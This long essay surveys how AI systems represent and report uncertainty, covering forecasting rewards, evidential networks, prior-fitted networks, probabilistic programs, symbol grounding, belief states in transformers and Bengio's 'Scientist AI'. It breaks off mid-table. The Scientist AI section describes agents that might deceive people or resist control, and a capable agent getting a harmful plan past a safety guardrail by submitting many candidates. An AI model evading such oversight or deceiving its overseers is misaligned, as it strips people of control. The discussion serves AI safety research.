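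It's worth being precise about what an honest forecast is honest about. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model to search dated news articles and then give probabilities for the possible outcomes. The scoring rule favours the best forecast given the articles the model found, which may be a poor forecast given everything published by that date. They call the difference between these two an information gap, and the difference between the model's forecast and the best one from its own articles a reporting gap. Suppose the articles it found support 0.7 but one it missed would have lowered this to 0.2. A model that says 0.7 has no reporting gap and a large information gap. Training reduced both, and lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version adds up the squared errors over all outcomes, and equal probabilities for every outcome scored 0.771.)

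A detail of the training algorithm can also change the probability a model learns to report. Ye and colleagues used an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question. Its standard version divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose the evidence supports 0.7 for an event, and rewards vary twice as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. The division then gives the two outcomes weights of 0.7/2 = 0.35 and 0.3, which pushes the forecast towards 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. In the experiments, dividing by the spread made the probabilities worse but hardly affected how often the top-ranked outcome was right, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

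Rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to write reasoning that rationalises it, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026). The stated probabilities can also be inconsistent. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to questions with only one right answer. The confidences in the different answers added up to about 1 on familiar questions, but on new ones they often added up to more than 1, which no probability distribution allows. The reward scores one answer at a time, so it doesn't directly penalise a model for giving 0.7 to each of two answers that can't both be right.

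### Evidential networks

Stated confidence is a single number, so it has the weakness that led Pei Wang to add a second one. Evidential deep learning, which Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, has a network output something like Wang's counts of evidence. As Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, describe it, the network gives each of K classes an amount of evidence eₖ, which can't be negative. The standard version adds 1 to each and treats the results, αₖ = eₖ + 1, as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over the possible sets of class probabilities. If S is the sum of the α values, then

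probability of class k = αₖ / S

uncertainty u = K / S

If the network outputs 5 units of evidence for flu and 1 against, adding 1 to each gives parameters of 6 and 2. The probability of flu is then 6/8, or 0.75, and u is 2/8, or 0.25. NARS's formula with k = 2 also gives six units of evidence a confidence of 6/8, and u is 1 minus that confidence. The network produces both numbers in one pass, whereas an ensemble of five networks needs five.

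However, NARS counts its evidence directly, while the evidential network has to learn its counts from patients who each have one label, flu or no flu. The labels don't include how many similar patients there were. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the losses in use therefore don't reward a network for representing its lack of knowledge faithfully.

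*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens for the two main kinds of loss. One kind scores only the average probability. Parameters of 6 and 2 give the same average as 600 and 200, so they get the same loss, and which pair training reaches is arbitrary. The other kind averages the loss over the whole distribution. For squared error, this average equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance. If the patient has flu, parameters of 6 and 2 give a loss of 0.0625 + 0.0208 = 0.083, while 600 and 200 give 0.063. If the patient doesn't have flu, the losses are 0.583 and 0.563. The larger parameters give a lower loss in both cases, so the model minimizes its loss by reporting unlimited evidence.

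Designers prevent this with a penalty for straying from the uniform distribution, multiplied by a constant λ. But λ then determines how much evidence the network reports. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi prove in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) that, for a common version of the loss, an ideally trained network gives every patient a total of 1/λ units of evidence. With two classes, u is 0.25 when λ = 1/6 and 0.02 when λ = 0.01, whether the training set had a hundred patients or a million.

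Jürgens and colleagues also tested the networks in a simulation. They trained an ordinary network separately on 100 fresh datasets of the same kind and recorded how much its predictions varied. An evidential network's spread should roughly match that variation, but the spreads differed substantially from it with training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 cases. Trying values of λ from 0 to 0.5 didn't fix the mismatch.

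Defenders have mostly replied by reinterpreting the counts. Liu and colleagues treat them as pseudo-counts in a tempered version of Bayes' rule, where a constant sets how much each observation contributes. They accept that the resulting uncertainty doesn't shrink to zero with unlimited data, and say that it measures the spread of the output distribution rather than uncertainty about the network's weights. This makes the formulas defensible but doesn't restore the meaning that made them attractive, because a doctor who reads "six units of evidence" will assume that more patients would have produced a larger number.

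A more modest defence is that the counts may still rank cases usefully. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to search-engine clicks, accepts the criticism and keeps the method as a heuristic. Jürgens and colleagues agree that many tasks, such as spotting unfamiliar inputs, need only a ranking. But the ranking isn't always good. In the *probly* benchmark on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, two evidential methods did worse than a single ordinary network at deciding which cases to decline, and were among the worst at detecting very unfamiliar images.

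Carlotti and colleagues propose tying the counts to data again. They train one model to predict the class and another to estimate how densely the training cases cluster around a given input. The evidence is then the number of training cases times the density times the class probability, so it grows with the data and falls in regions with few training cases. This is much closer to a real count, but the density depends on the units of the inputs. If the hospital records temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, the density per degree and the evidence both fall by a factor of 1.8 unless the designer fixes a scale, so a person still has to define what counts as "a similar patient."

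### Prior-fitted networks

Designers can also make a network's output meaningful by choosing training data for which the best possible output is a known quantity. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2022) did this in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. The designer writes a simulator that draws a random rule from a prior, uses that rule to generate a small dataset, and hides one label. The network receives the visible examples, outputs probabilities for the hidden label, and gets a logarithmic score. This repeats over a very large number of simulated datasets.

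A simulator could pick a flu rate between 0 and 1, with all rates equally likely, and then generate five patients with that rate. In two thirds of the simulated groups where three of the first four patients have flu, the fifth has it too. A network trained to predict the fifth patient from the first four gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, so its ideal output after three cases in four is 0.67. This is the posterior mean that Bayes' rule gives for a uniform prior, although no designer specified a step in which the network applies Bayes' rule to the flu rate. Once trained, the network can take a real dataset and give an approximate posterior prediction in one pass, without changing its weights.

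TabPFN applies this to tables such as patient records. Its simulator generates tables from random networks of causes and effects, and its designers trained the version they described in *Nature* in 2025 on around 100 million of them. They report that, on classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

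The result shows that TabPFN predicts well, but not that its 0.67 is the correct posterior. Researchers can check that directly only when they can calculate the posterior some other way. Müller and colleagues ran this check for Gaussian processes, a standard statistical model with exact formulas, and found a near-perfect match. No such formula exists for TabPFN's much richer prior.

Even an exact match would give the posterior only under the simulator's assumptions. If a hospital's records contain a pattern the simulator almost never generates, such as two clinics copying each other's diagnoses, the network has had little training in how to weigh that evidence. This is the familiar problem of choosing a prior, except that the prior is now a program that generates tables. People can inspect that program and sample from it, which they can't do with the tendencies a language model has learned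 from text. But few doctors could judge whether a hundred million random tables fairly represent their patients.

A prior-fitted network also gives only the prediction, 0.67, without a count of the evidence behind it. A user can test how sensitive the prediction is to new evidence by adding an imaginary fifth patient to the input and seeing how far the output moves. With a uniform prior, a fifth patient without flu should lower it to 0.57.

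### Language models that write probabilistic programs

A language model can also leave the calculation to a separate inference engine. In *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates an English description into a probabilistic program, which contains random choices and can be conditioned on observations. The inference engine then calculates the posterior.

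For the coronavirus test, the program would simulate patients who are each infected with probability 0.2 and a test that is right with probability 0.8. It would keep only the runs in which the test is positive and report the share in which the patient is infected, which is again 50%. If the user adds that the patient's partner is infected, the language model writes a new line and the engine recalculates. The language model supplies broad knowledge of what depends on what, which the designers of Pathfinder had to collect from an expert over years. The engine guarantees that the resulting numbers obey the laws of probability.

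The best-known figures for this division of labour come from *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), in which language models translated logic puzzles into formal statements for a solver. *Logic-LM* reported an average improvement of 39.2% over asking the model directly and 18.4% over asking it to reason step by step. Models have since become far better at reasoning without a solver, so the gap may be much smaller today.

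The 50% has a clear meaning because it follows from a program that anyone can read, but the program may not describe the patient accurately. Suppose the model reads the nurse's note and the referral letter, both based on one thermometer reading, and writes them into the program as independent observations. The engine will then repeat MYCIN's error and report a 41% chance of flu instead of 22%. A reviewer can at least find the mistake in the program and correct one line.

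Justin Domke's *Large Language Bayes* (2025) deals with this by having the language model write many programs and averaging their answers, giving more weight to programs that make the observed data more probable. If the model is equally likely to write either version of the fever program, and the correct one makes the hospital's records three times as probable, the average is 0.25 × 41% + 0.75 × 22%, or about 27%. The language model serves as the prior over programs, so a program it never writes gets no weight, even if it is correct.

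Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, reverse the roles, again using logic. A formal reasoner runs the argument and queries a language model about each basic claim, first on whether it can verify the claim and then on whether it can refute it. For "America was discovered in 1492", the model could do neither, since the answer depends on whose discovery counts. Using two queries distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence. The reasoner stores each reply so that a claim's value can't change during a proof. Allen and colleagues prove that the logic remains sound under this arrangement, but the guarantee covers only the steps between claims, so if the model verifies a false claim, the reasoner will draw valid conclusions from it.

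### Bengio's Scientist AI

The most ambitious version of this position is a proposal for AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, worries that companies are building agents that pursue goals, and that a sufficiently capable one could deceive people or resist their control. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world and only explains and predicts. One neural network would generate theories that account for the available data, and another would answer questions with probabilities that take all the plausible theories into account. Both would be trained to approximate the Bayesian answer.

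Such a system could act as a guardrail for an agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm and block it if that probability is too high. The argument for using a posterior is that several theories may fit the data about equally well but imply different levels of danger. Suppose the risk of an action is 0.1% under one theory, which has a probability of 0.6, and 50% under another, which has a probability of 0.4. A system that used only the more probable theory would report 0.1% and allow the action. Averaging the two risks, weighted by the theories' probabilities, gives about 20%.

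In an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues go further and look for the most cautious theory that is still plausible, which would give 50% here. They prove bounds on the true risk under certain conditions, including that the true theory is among those the system considers.

The main objection is that these arguments apply to the exact posterior, while the system would have only a network's approximation of it. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computation. But nobody can check it by calculating the exact probability that an action will cause a catastrophe, or by collecting enough catastrophes to test calibration. The agent's search for a plan makes the errors worse. If the guardrail has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each harmful plan, independently of the others, an agent that submits 300 such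 plans has about a 95% chance of getting at least one approved. A guardrail that is well calibrated on ordinary actions could therefore be badly overconfident about the ones that a capable agent selects.

Bengio's proposal partly addresses this, since a cautious guardrail can block actions whenever plausible theories disagree, though it would also block many harmless actions. This helps only if the network generates the theory that predicts harm and gives it weight.

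## What ties a measure of uncertainty to the world

Suppose a program receives a camera image of wet pavement one morning and stores the number 0.9 in a variable called "rained". Reading this as a 90% probability that it rained overnight requires two assumptions. The first is that the variable is about rain, rather than sprinklers or wet pavement in general. The second is that 0.9 is a probability, rather than just a high score on some scale. Either assumption can fail on its own. The variable can track rain closely but always be too high, or it can hold an accurate probability for a different event.

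### What makes a variable be about rain

In a 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth argues that probabilistic models are no better grounded than neural networks. The example is a small causal model of the kind Judea Pearl uses. The season affects how often it rains and how often people run the sprinkler, either can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Replacing the names with random strings would make the diagram harder to understand but leave every calculation the same, as with flu(a) in the flu program. The same code could describe Wentworth's sleep. The season would affect room temperature and exercise, both would affect sleep quality, and sleep would affect the next day's productivity.

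Researchers who interpret neural networks try to find out what a neuron or pattern of activity corresponds to in the world, such as a neuron that responds reliably to trees. The equivalent task for a causal model is to work out what a node corresponds to without relying on its name. Wentworth thinks we are no more able to do this for nodes than for neurons. The names may even do harm, because a reader who sees "sprinkler" on a node will assume somebody has already settled what it stands for.

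The complaint goes back to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, whose paper *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) objected to "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that researchers gave to parts of their programs. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent", and should instead call it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes it understands.

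Wentworth's post doesn't mention McDermott, but it calls node names "suggestively-named LISP tokens" (LISP was the main programming language of early AI) and applies much the same test. But McDermott was asking whether a piece of code does what its name suggests, which people can partly find out by running it, while Wentworth asks whether a variable corresponds to something outside the program, which they can't find out by running the program alone.

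Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), applies the warning to benchmark names, which have led to headlines about machines that read better than people. The warning also applies to measures of uncertainty. The evidential networks described earlier output a quantity called "evidence", but under one common loss this quantity need not grow with the number of training cases.

### Replies to the label argument

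Some readers of Wentworth's post replied that designers ground the symbols by deciding how inputs map to variables. If the "rained" node takes its value from a rain gauge, renaming it G0034 leaves the gauge connected. This seems a good reply, because the program's behaviour depends on that connection but not on the name. Names do matter while people are building a model. Pathfinder's pathologist could supply probabilities only because he knew which disease or slide feature each node stood for.

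But connecting a node to a gauge makes the node represent whatever the gauge registers, which may include water from a neighbour's sprinkler. Designers of neural networks also define the inputs and outputs. The flu network's input units, for example, stand for symptoms because somebody set them up that way. The two designs differ mainly between the inputs and outputs, where an expert has thought about each node in a hand-built belief network but nobody has assigned meanings to the units in a neural network.

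Wentworth answered that large hand-written programs have the same problem. Their variables come to mean something other than what their names suggest, and many ordinary bugs are of this kind. For example, "age" in a hospital program might hold the patient's age at first admission. Wentworth accepted that the problem is much worse in automatically generated systems than in hand-written ones of the same size. One reader thought this abandoned the claim in the post's title. Wentworth replied that a fair comparison requires systems that solve the same problems. Nobody can write by hand a probabilistic model that does everything a deep network does, so a program would have to generate most of it, and its nodes would not have reliable names.

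Steven Byrnes, who reviewed the post, agreed with its main point but thought the title too strong. A probabilistic program with five parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 unlabelled ones for the same task, but if the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, people can't understand either. Another reader doubted that the difference in parameter counts would usually be large, because a flexible probabilistic model needs about as many parameters as a network unless people already understand the process well, as in a physics experiment, or the data are too noisy to support anything but a simple model.

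In a separate discussion, a critic pointed to large symbolic models that people can still work with, such as GLEAMviz, which simulates how epidemics spread around the world. Perhaps no single person understands the whole program, but people wrote each part for a known purpose. GLEAMviz is a good counterexample to the idea that size alone makes a model opaque. It is weaker evidence about a model of the same size learned from data.

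Wentworth is right that a node's name is no evidence of what it represents. But the conclusion that the two kinds of system are equally hard to interpret only follows for models much larger than any that experts have built by hand. In a network like Mr Holmes's, with five nodes and a known source for each observation, someone can check each variable in turn.

### What makes the number mean 0.9

Suppose the variable does refer to rain. Somebody checked ten earlier wet mornings and found that nine followed a rainy night, so the program gives 0.9 whenever the pavement is wet. A neighbour then installs a sprinkler, and only 70 of the next 100 wet mornings follow a rainy night. The program still gives 0.9, and a watering system connected to it treats anything above 0.8 as rain, so the garden goes unwatered on the other 30 mornings.

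Whether 0.9 was the right number depends on what it means. It was 20 percentage points too high as a long-run frequency, but correct on the first of those mornings as a summary of the evidence. If its meaning lies in how it affects action, 0.9 was wrong for the program and the watering system together, because they operated as they would if rain were certain.

The frequency answer has the advantage that an outsider can check it by measuring calibration, without knowing how the program works internally. However, the outsider must already know which event the number is about, because a set of forecasts of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated for any event that happened on nine tenths of the occasions, even one the program was not forecasting.

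The outsider must also choose which forecasts to group together. Suppose another program gives rain a probability of 0.9 on 50 winter mornings and 50 summer mornings, and all of the winter mornings but only 40 of the summer ones followed rain. The program is perfectly calibrated over the year, but underconfident in winter and overconfident in summer. The outsider could divide the mornings further, by temperature or wind, until each group contained a single morning that either followed rain or didn't. How finely to divide them depends on what the user needs the forecast for, so calibration alone can't fully determine what 0.9 means.

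### Evidence the system has met

For Pei Wang, a measure of uncertainty summarises the system's own experience. *Experience-Grounded Semantics* (Wang, 2004) contrasts this with model-theoretic semantics, the standard account of meaning for formal languages, which the logician Alfred Tarski founded. In that account, someone describes the world in a second language and maps each term of the formal language to an object in the description. A statement is true if it maps to a fact. This suits mathematics, where a proof holds whatever its symbols stand for.

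Wang thinks such a mapping can't explain what "rain" means to a reasoning program. It specifies what the word means to the designers, but the program may have no access to the mapping. The account also assumes a complete and consistent description of the relevant part of the world, which a system that keeps receiving new and conflicting information never has.

In Wang's system, NARS, the meaning of a term is its experienced relations with other terms. The basic statements have the form "S is a kind of P", as in "ravens are birds". The meaning of "bird" consists of its extension, which is every S the system has met in "S is a kind of bird", and its intension, which is every P it has met in "a bird is a kind of P". The term means nothing to the system before it appears in the input, and its meaning grows as more statements arrive.

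NARS takes the evidence for a statement from the same two sets, counting both shared instances and shared properties to calculate a frequency and a confidence.

Defining evidence risks circularity, because statements in the system's real input already come with frequencies and confidences. Wang avoids this by first defining evidence for an idealised input in which every statement is simply true. That ideal case then serves as the standard for measuring every other belief, so a confidence can stand for ideal observations the system never made.

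The psychologist Stevan Harnad objects that defining symbols by other symbols is like learning a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language. Wang replies that the relations between symbols in NARS come from its interactions with its environment, so they aren't arbitrary. The relation "is a kind of" is built into the inference rules, so NARS can use it even when every other term in a statement is new. Typed sentences are real experience, though much coarser than sight or touch. If NARS later gets a camera, images will become part of what its terms mean.

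Wentworth's renaming test is still a problem for this account. Suppose one user types reports about rain and pavements into one copy of NARS, and another user types reports with the same structure about exercise and sleep into a second copy. The two copies would hold the same relations and numbers. Wang can accept this, because he doesn't think the object a term refers to fixes its meaning. But the 0.9 in the first copy is no more about rain than the 0.9 in the second, at least until something like a camera or gauge supplies part of the input. One critic has gone further and argued that, once the system's whole history is on record, the semantics is nothing but syntax.

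Wang also accepts that someone who controls the input can make NARS strongly believe something false. He says that calling the belief false is then the observer's judgment, based on knowledge the system lacks. That is a fair defence of the system's reasoning, but someone relying on the system to decide whether to water the garden still needs to know whether it rained.

The probability supported by the evidence can move back toward the actual frequency if the program receives the outcomes. After all 110 wet mornings, it would have recorded 79 cases of rain, a frequency of 0.72, close to the new rate of 0.70. This requires feedback and a fairly stable environment, and in the meantime the program's forecasts are justified by its evidence but badly calibrated.

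### The number's role in action

Computer scientists often define the meaning of an expression by what it makes a machine do. Rosa similarly requires that a stored 0.9 for rain have the right effects to count as a state of uncertainty. For example, the program should answer 0.1 when asked for the probability that the night was dry. If it answered 1, it would not be uncertain about rain, whatever number it had stored.

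A neural network does nothing further with the numbers in its output layer, so those numbers can only be a state of uncertainty if the network belongs to a larger system that uses them. In Rosa's example, a network gives a statement a confidence of 0.85, and an algorithm in the larger system accepts any statement with a confidence above 0.8. The system then treats the statement as certain when it acts and draws further conclusions.

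Rosa argues that this system as a whole isn't uncertain, because the 0.85 never makes it hesitate over a decision that depends on the statement. Saying instead that the system is uncertain but ignores its uncertainty would also require a rule for when a whole inherits the uncertainty of its parts. Suppose one network is unsure about a question, another is certain, and the system always follows the certain one. It seems wrong to call that system uncertain, even though one of its parts is.

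A single network raises the same difficulty. Suppose an output unit receives a signal that registers the probability of rain, and gives 1 if the signal is at least 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Most people would say this network jumps to conclusions, not that it is uncertain and ignores its uncertainty. Yet it discards a probability just as the larger system does. Rosa prefers to deny that there is uncertainty in any of these cases because that is simpler, but admits that we can then no longer make the natural complaint that the system ignores its own uncertainty.

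Another objection to Rosa's view is that acting on a statement is not the same as being certain of it. If acting on a true statement gains 1 and acting on a false one loses 4, the break-even probability is 0.8. An agent with a confidence of 0.85 should then act, for an expected gain of 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. If every decision had those stakes, the 0.8 rule would be a good way to use the network's uncertainty. But the rule can fail when the stakes change. If acting on a false statement lost 9, the system would still act, for an expected loss of 0.50.

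The system's further conclusions support Rosa better. If it accepts ten independent statements, each with a probability of 0.85, it will also accept that all ten are true, which has a probability of about 20%.

Even in Rosa's example the number has some effect, since the rule would not have accepted the statement at 0.75. But 0.81 and 0.99 would have the same effect as 0.85. If an engineer squared every output and lowered the threshold to 0.64, the stored number would be 0.72 and the system would act exactly as before, so its behaviour can't determine whether its confidence is 0.85 or 0.72. Behaviour fixes a number's meaning much more precisely when a system's decisions respond to small differences in the number, as they would if it accepted or refused bets at many different odds.

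Rosa's categories may leave room for a compromise. Rosa calls a program implicitly uncertain about a conjunction if it could calculate the probability from what it already stores. One could also call the larger system implicitly uncertain, since its network has already produced the 0.85 and only a rule keeps the system from using it. The distinction matters for repairs because an engineer can delete the rule in a minute, while a network that outputs 1 for anything likely probably needs retraining.

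### Chalmers's thought log

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) sets out a programme for finding out how confident a whole AI system is. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* proposes describing AI systems by their propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards statements, such as believing that it rained, wanting it to have rained, or having a credence of 0.9 that it did. Finding which concepts are active in a network isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the network was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

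The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. The idea is modeled on the philosopher David Lewis's 1974 problem of how to work out, from a complete physical description of a man called Karl, what he believes and wants. Researchers can actually have nearly complete knowledge of an AI system's computation.

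Chalmers avoids the question of whether machines have minds by using a broader notion of attitude. Under this notion, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

In most philosophical theories, what an internal state represents depends on the information it carries, how it is used, or both. A state carries information about rain if it correlates with rain under the relevant conditions, and it is used to represent rain if it leads to behaviour directed at rain, such as fetching an umbrella. Chalmers reports that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use is often compatible with several interpretations. The two seem to conflict in Rosa's example, where the network's output carries the information "0.85" but the system uses it as certainty. A thought log would need to record both or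 have a rule for choosing between them. Chalmers suggests that a log could also name the mechanism behind each attitude, which would help here because the log could then show the network's number and the rule that overrides it.

In early 2025 Chalmers found no broad and reliable technique for thought logging, and he expected the work to take decades. One obstacle is that training a probe for "it rained" requires examples in which researchers know whether it rained. This kind of ground truth is easy to get for positions in a board game but much harder to get for most of what people ask about. A standard probe also tests for one statement chosen in advance, while a useful log would have to include beliefs nobody had thought to test for. Methods that find features without a target chosen in advance mostly find concepts, not whole statements. Models that reason in text produce whole statements,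 sometimes with probabilities, but the text may leave out or misdescribe what led to the answer.

Degrees of belief are particularly difficult to probe for. Chalmers says that probes suit belief-like states and don't obviously extend to probabilities. One difficulty is choosing the training labels. A probe trained on whether it rained estimates the probability of rain given the network's hidden state. It might give a well-calibrated 0.7 while the system behaves as if the probability were 0.95. To train a probe for the system's own credence, researchers would need examples labelled with that credence, which is what they are trying to discover.

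Many philosophers hold that what a state represents depends partly on its surroundings, a view called externalism. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a distant planet has a liquid that looks just like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid, even if they are internally identical to us. If externalism is right, examining a network's internals alone cannot establish what its states represent.

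Chalmers suggests also giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or using descriptions that depend on fewer such facts, such as "the clear liquid around here". For the wet pavement, that might produce the entry "credence 0.9 that water fell on the ground last night". The entry could be accurate and still leave open whether the water came from a cloud or a sprinkler.

Finally, a system may have no stable attitude to record. Chalmers thinks a language model whose answer changes with the wording of a question may make different judgments at different times and have no settled belief. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. If three wordings produced 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, there would be no single credence to record in a thought log.

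### What each position still owes

Designers who store probabilities can state what 0.9 would mean, but they still need a way to check that the variable "rained" continues to correspond to rain after the neighbour buys a sprinkler or the program starts adding its own variables. An expert can check a few dozen nodes by hand, but not millions. Wang's account defines the number exactly in terms of evidence, but it does not yet explain what makes that evidence about the weather when a system receives only typed sentences.

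Those who prefer learned representations can point out that real rain affected the training data, so the network's states may carry information about rain even if nobody has named those states. But they still need a way to find which state expresses the system's uncertainty, and on what scale, before a mistake reveals it. Testing behaviour helps, but a test at one set of stakes can't distinguish a probability of 0.85 from certainty if both lead to the same action.

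When a system learns its own internal representations but reports a probability, that probability refers to a specified event and is scored against recorded outcomes. Errors in the records carry over into the reports. If the rain gauge that supplied the training labels also counted water from sprinklers, the reports will be calibrated to the gauge's readings rather than to rain. Designers also have to connect the reported probability to what the system does next. The calibration rewards described earlier score only the confidence a model states, so a model could learn to report an accurate 0.7 and then act as if it were certain.

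## Whether trained networks come to compute probabilities

Much of the dispute would disappear if ordinary training made networks compute posteriors, because a designer could then train whatever network worked best and read the probabilities out of it. To test whether training has this effect, researchers mostly use small prediction tasks for which they can calculate the correct posterior.

### A belief update by hand

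Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it produces a 1 with probability 0.8 if it is in A and 0.3 if it is in B, and otherwise a 0. It then stays in its current state with probability 0.9. Someone who sees only the digits wants to predict the next one. (Statisticians call such a process a hidden Markov model.)

The observer starts at even odds and sees a 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the process was in A is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73. The process may have switched since, so the probability that it is in A now is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.68. The probability of another 1 is therefore 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.64. The same steps then raise the probability of A from 0.68 to 0.78 if the next digit is a 1, or lower it to 0.40 if it is a 0.

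The pair of probabilities at any point, here 0.68 for A and 0.32 for B, is the observer's belief state. It summarises everything in the past digits that helps predict later ones, so the observer can forget the digits themselves. A count of the 1s wouldn't be enough, because recent digits are better evidence about the current state. The probability of A is 0.40 after a 1 followed by a 0, but 0.51 after a 0 followed by a 1.

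There is good reason to expect training to produce the 0.64. Language models learn mainly by minimising cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token (a word or word fragment) that came next. Prior-fitted networks train on the same logarithmic score, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible output is again the correct posterior prediction. But this reasoning applies only to the output, and a network could produce 0.64 without computing 0.68, for example by memorising how often a 1 follows each short sequence.

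### Belief states inside small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the belief state itself in small transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models. One of these models had three hidden states, so its belief states are points in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points that actual sequences lead to form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear probe to predict the correct belief state for every input sequence from the 64 activations in the transformer's last layer, and the probe's outputs reproduced the fractal.

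In one control, a probe fitted to 20% of the sequences worked about as well on the other 80%. In another, shuffling the belief states among the sequences led the probe to put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

These controls don't rule out that the probe was reading the network's prediction. In the two-state example, the probability of a 1 is always 0.3 plus half the probability of A, so a probe could recover the probability of A (0.68) from an activation that carried only the probability of a 1 (0.64). The three-state process has a similar problem. Shai and colleagues therefore used another process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but an observer must remember the first to predict the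 third.

On this process, the distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but they matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network was keeping information that it needed only for later predictions. The probe had to combine activations from all the layers to find this information, because the last layer is used only to predict the next token and had lost some of the distinctions between belief states. This is probably the strongest result in favour of learned belief states.

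A transformer can't easily update beliefs the way the observer did. The observer computed each belief from the one before, but attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, handles all earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes what a one-layer transformer does instead. Attention starts from the belief held before any evidence and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, equal to the change that token would cause by itself. The correction shrinks exponentially with the token's distance from the current position.

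In the two-state example, a single 1 moves the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.68, a correction of 0.18, which shrinks by a fifth at each further step. A run of 1s then gives the following values:

| Digits seen | Exact probability of A | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1, 1 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.84 | 1.04 |

The sums are too high, and the last isn't a valid probability. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the activations after attention formed a fractal that matched their formula for such sums and differed from the true belief states. The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, then transformed this fractal into nearly the correct shape. The network therefore computed approximately the Bayesian answer by a different method from Bayes' rule.

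A posterior over many unknowns can be too large to store. In *Transformers learn factored representations* by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), each token combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes, though nothing in the data marked the separate processes. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes ten. The trained network used about 11, even when it had room for all 242.

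The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the correct beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so ten numbers no longer capture them. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and added more only later, as further training improved their predictions. Their early representation amounts to a false assumption of independence, like the one made by the builders of the early version of Pathfinder. In these processes, however, each belief corresponds exactly to a prediction about part of the next token, so the experiment can't show that the network represents beliefs in addition to predictions.

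### Bayesian wind tunnels

Memorisation is hard to rule out when every training sequence comes from the same process. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses a new problem for each sequence, drawn from a space too large to memorise. The paper calls these tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" because the correct posterior is known at every step.

In one task, a random rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. The network sees some of the pairs and must predict the output for a new input. After four pairs, 16 outputs remain equally likely, so the correct entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. After 12 pairs, it is 3 bits. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the correct entropy to within 0.003 bits on average over 2,000 new rules, out of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules.

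The other main task used hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Each sequence began with the probabilities of a new model, and the network had to apply them. On sequences of the length it had trained on, 20 observations, its average error was 0.000075 bits. At 50 observations it was 0.029 bits, nearly 400 times larger but still small compared with the 2.3 bits of a uniform guess among five symbols. The error rose smoothly past the training length, which suggests the network learned a procedure it could repeat rather than a separate calculation for each position.

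Two different distributions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probabilities directly. On average, the network put about 3% of its probability in the wrong places on the pairing task and 2% on the hidden Markov task. Its probabilities are very close to the posterior, though the paper's word "exact" slightly overstates the match.

The result also depended on the type of network. These are the average entropy errors when the researchers compared four designs:

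| Design | Pairing task (bits) | Hidden Markov task (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
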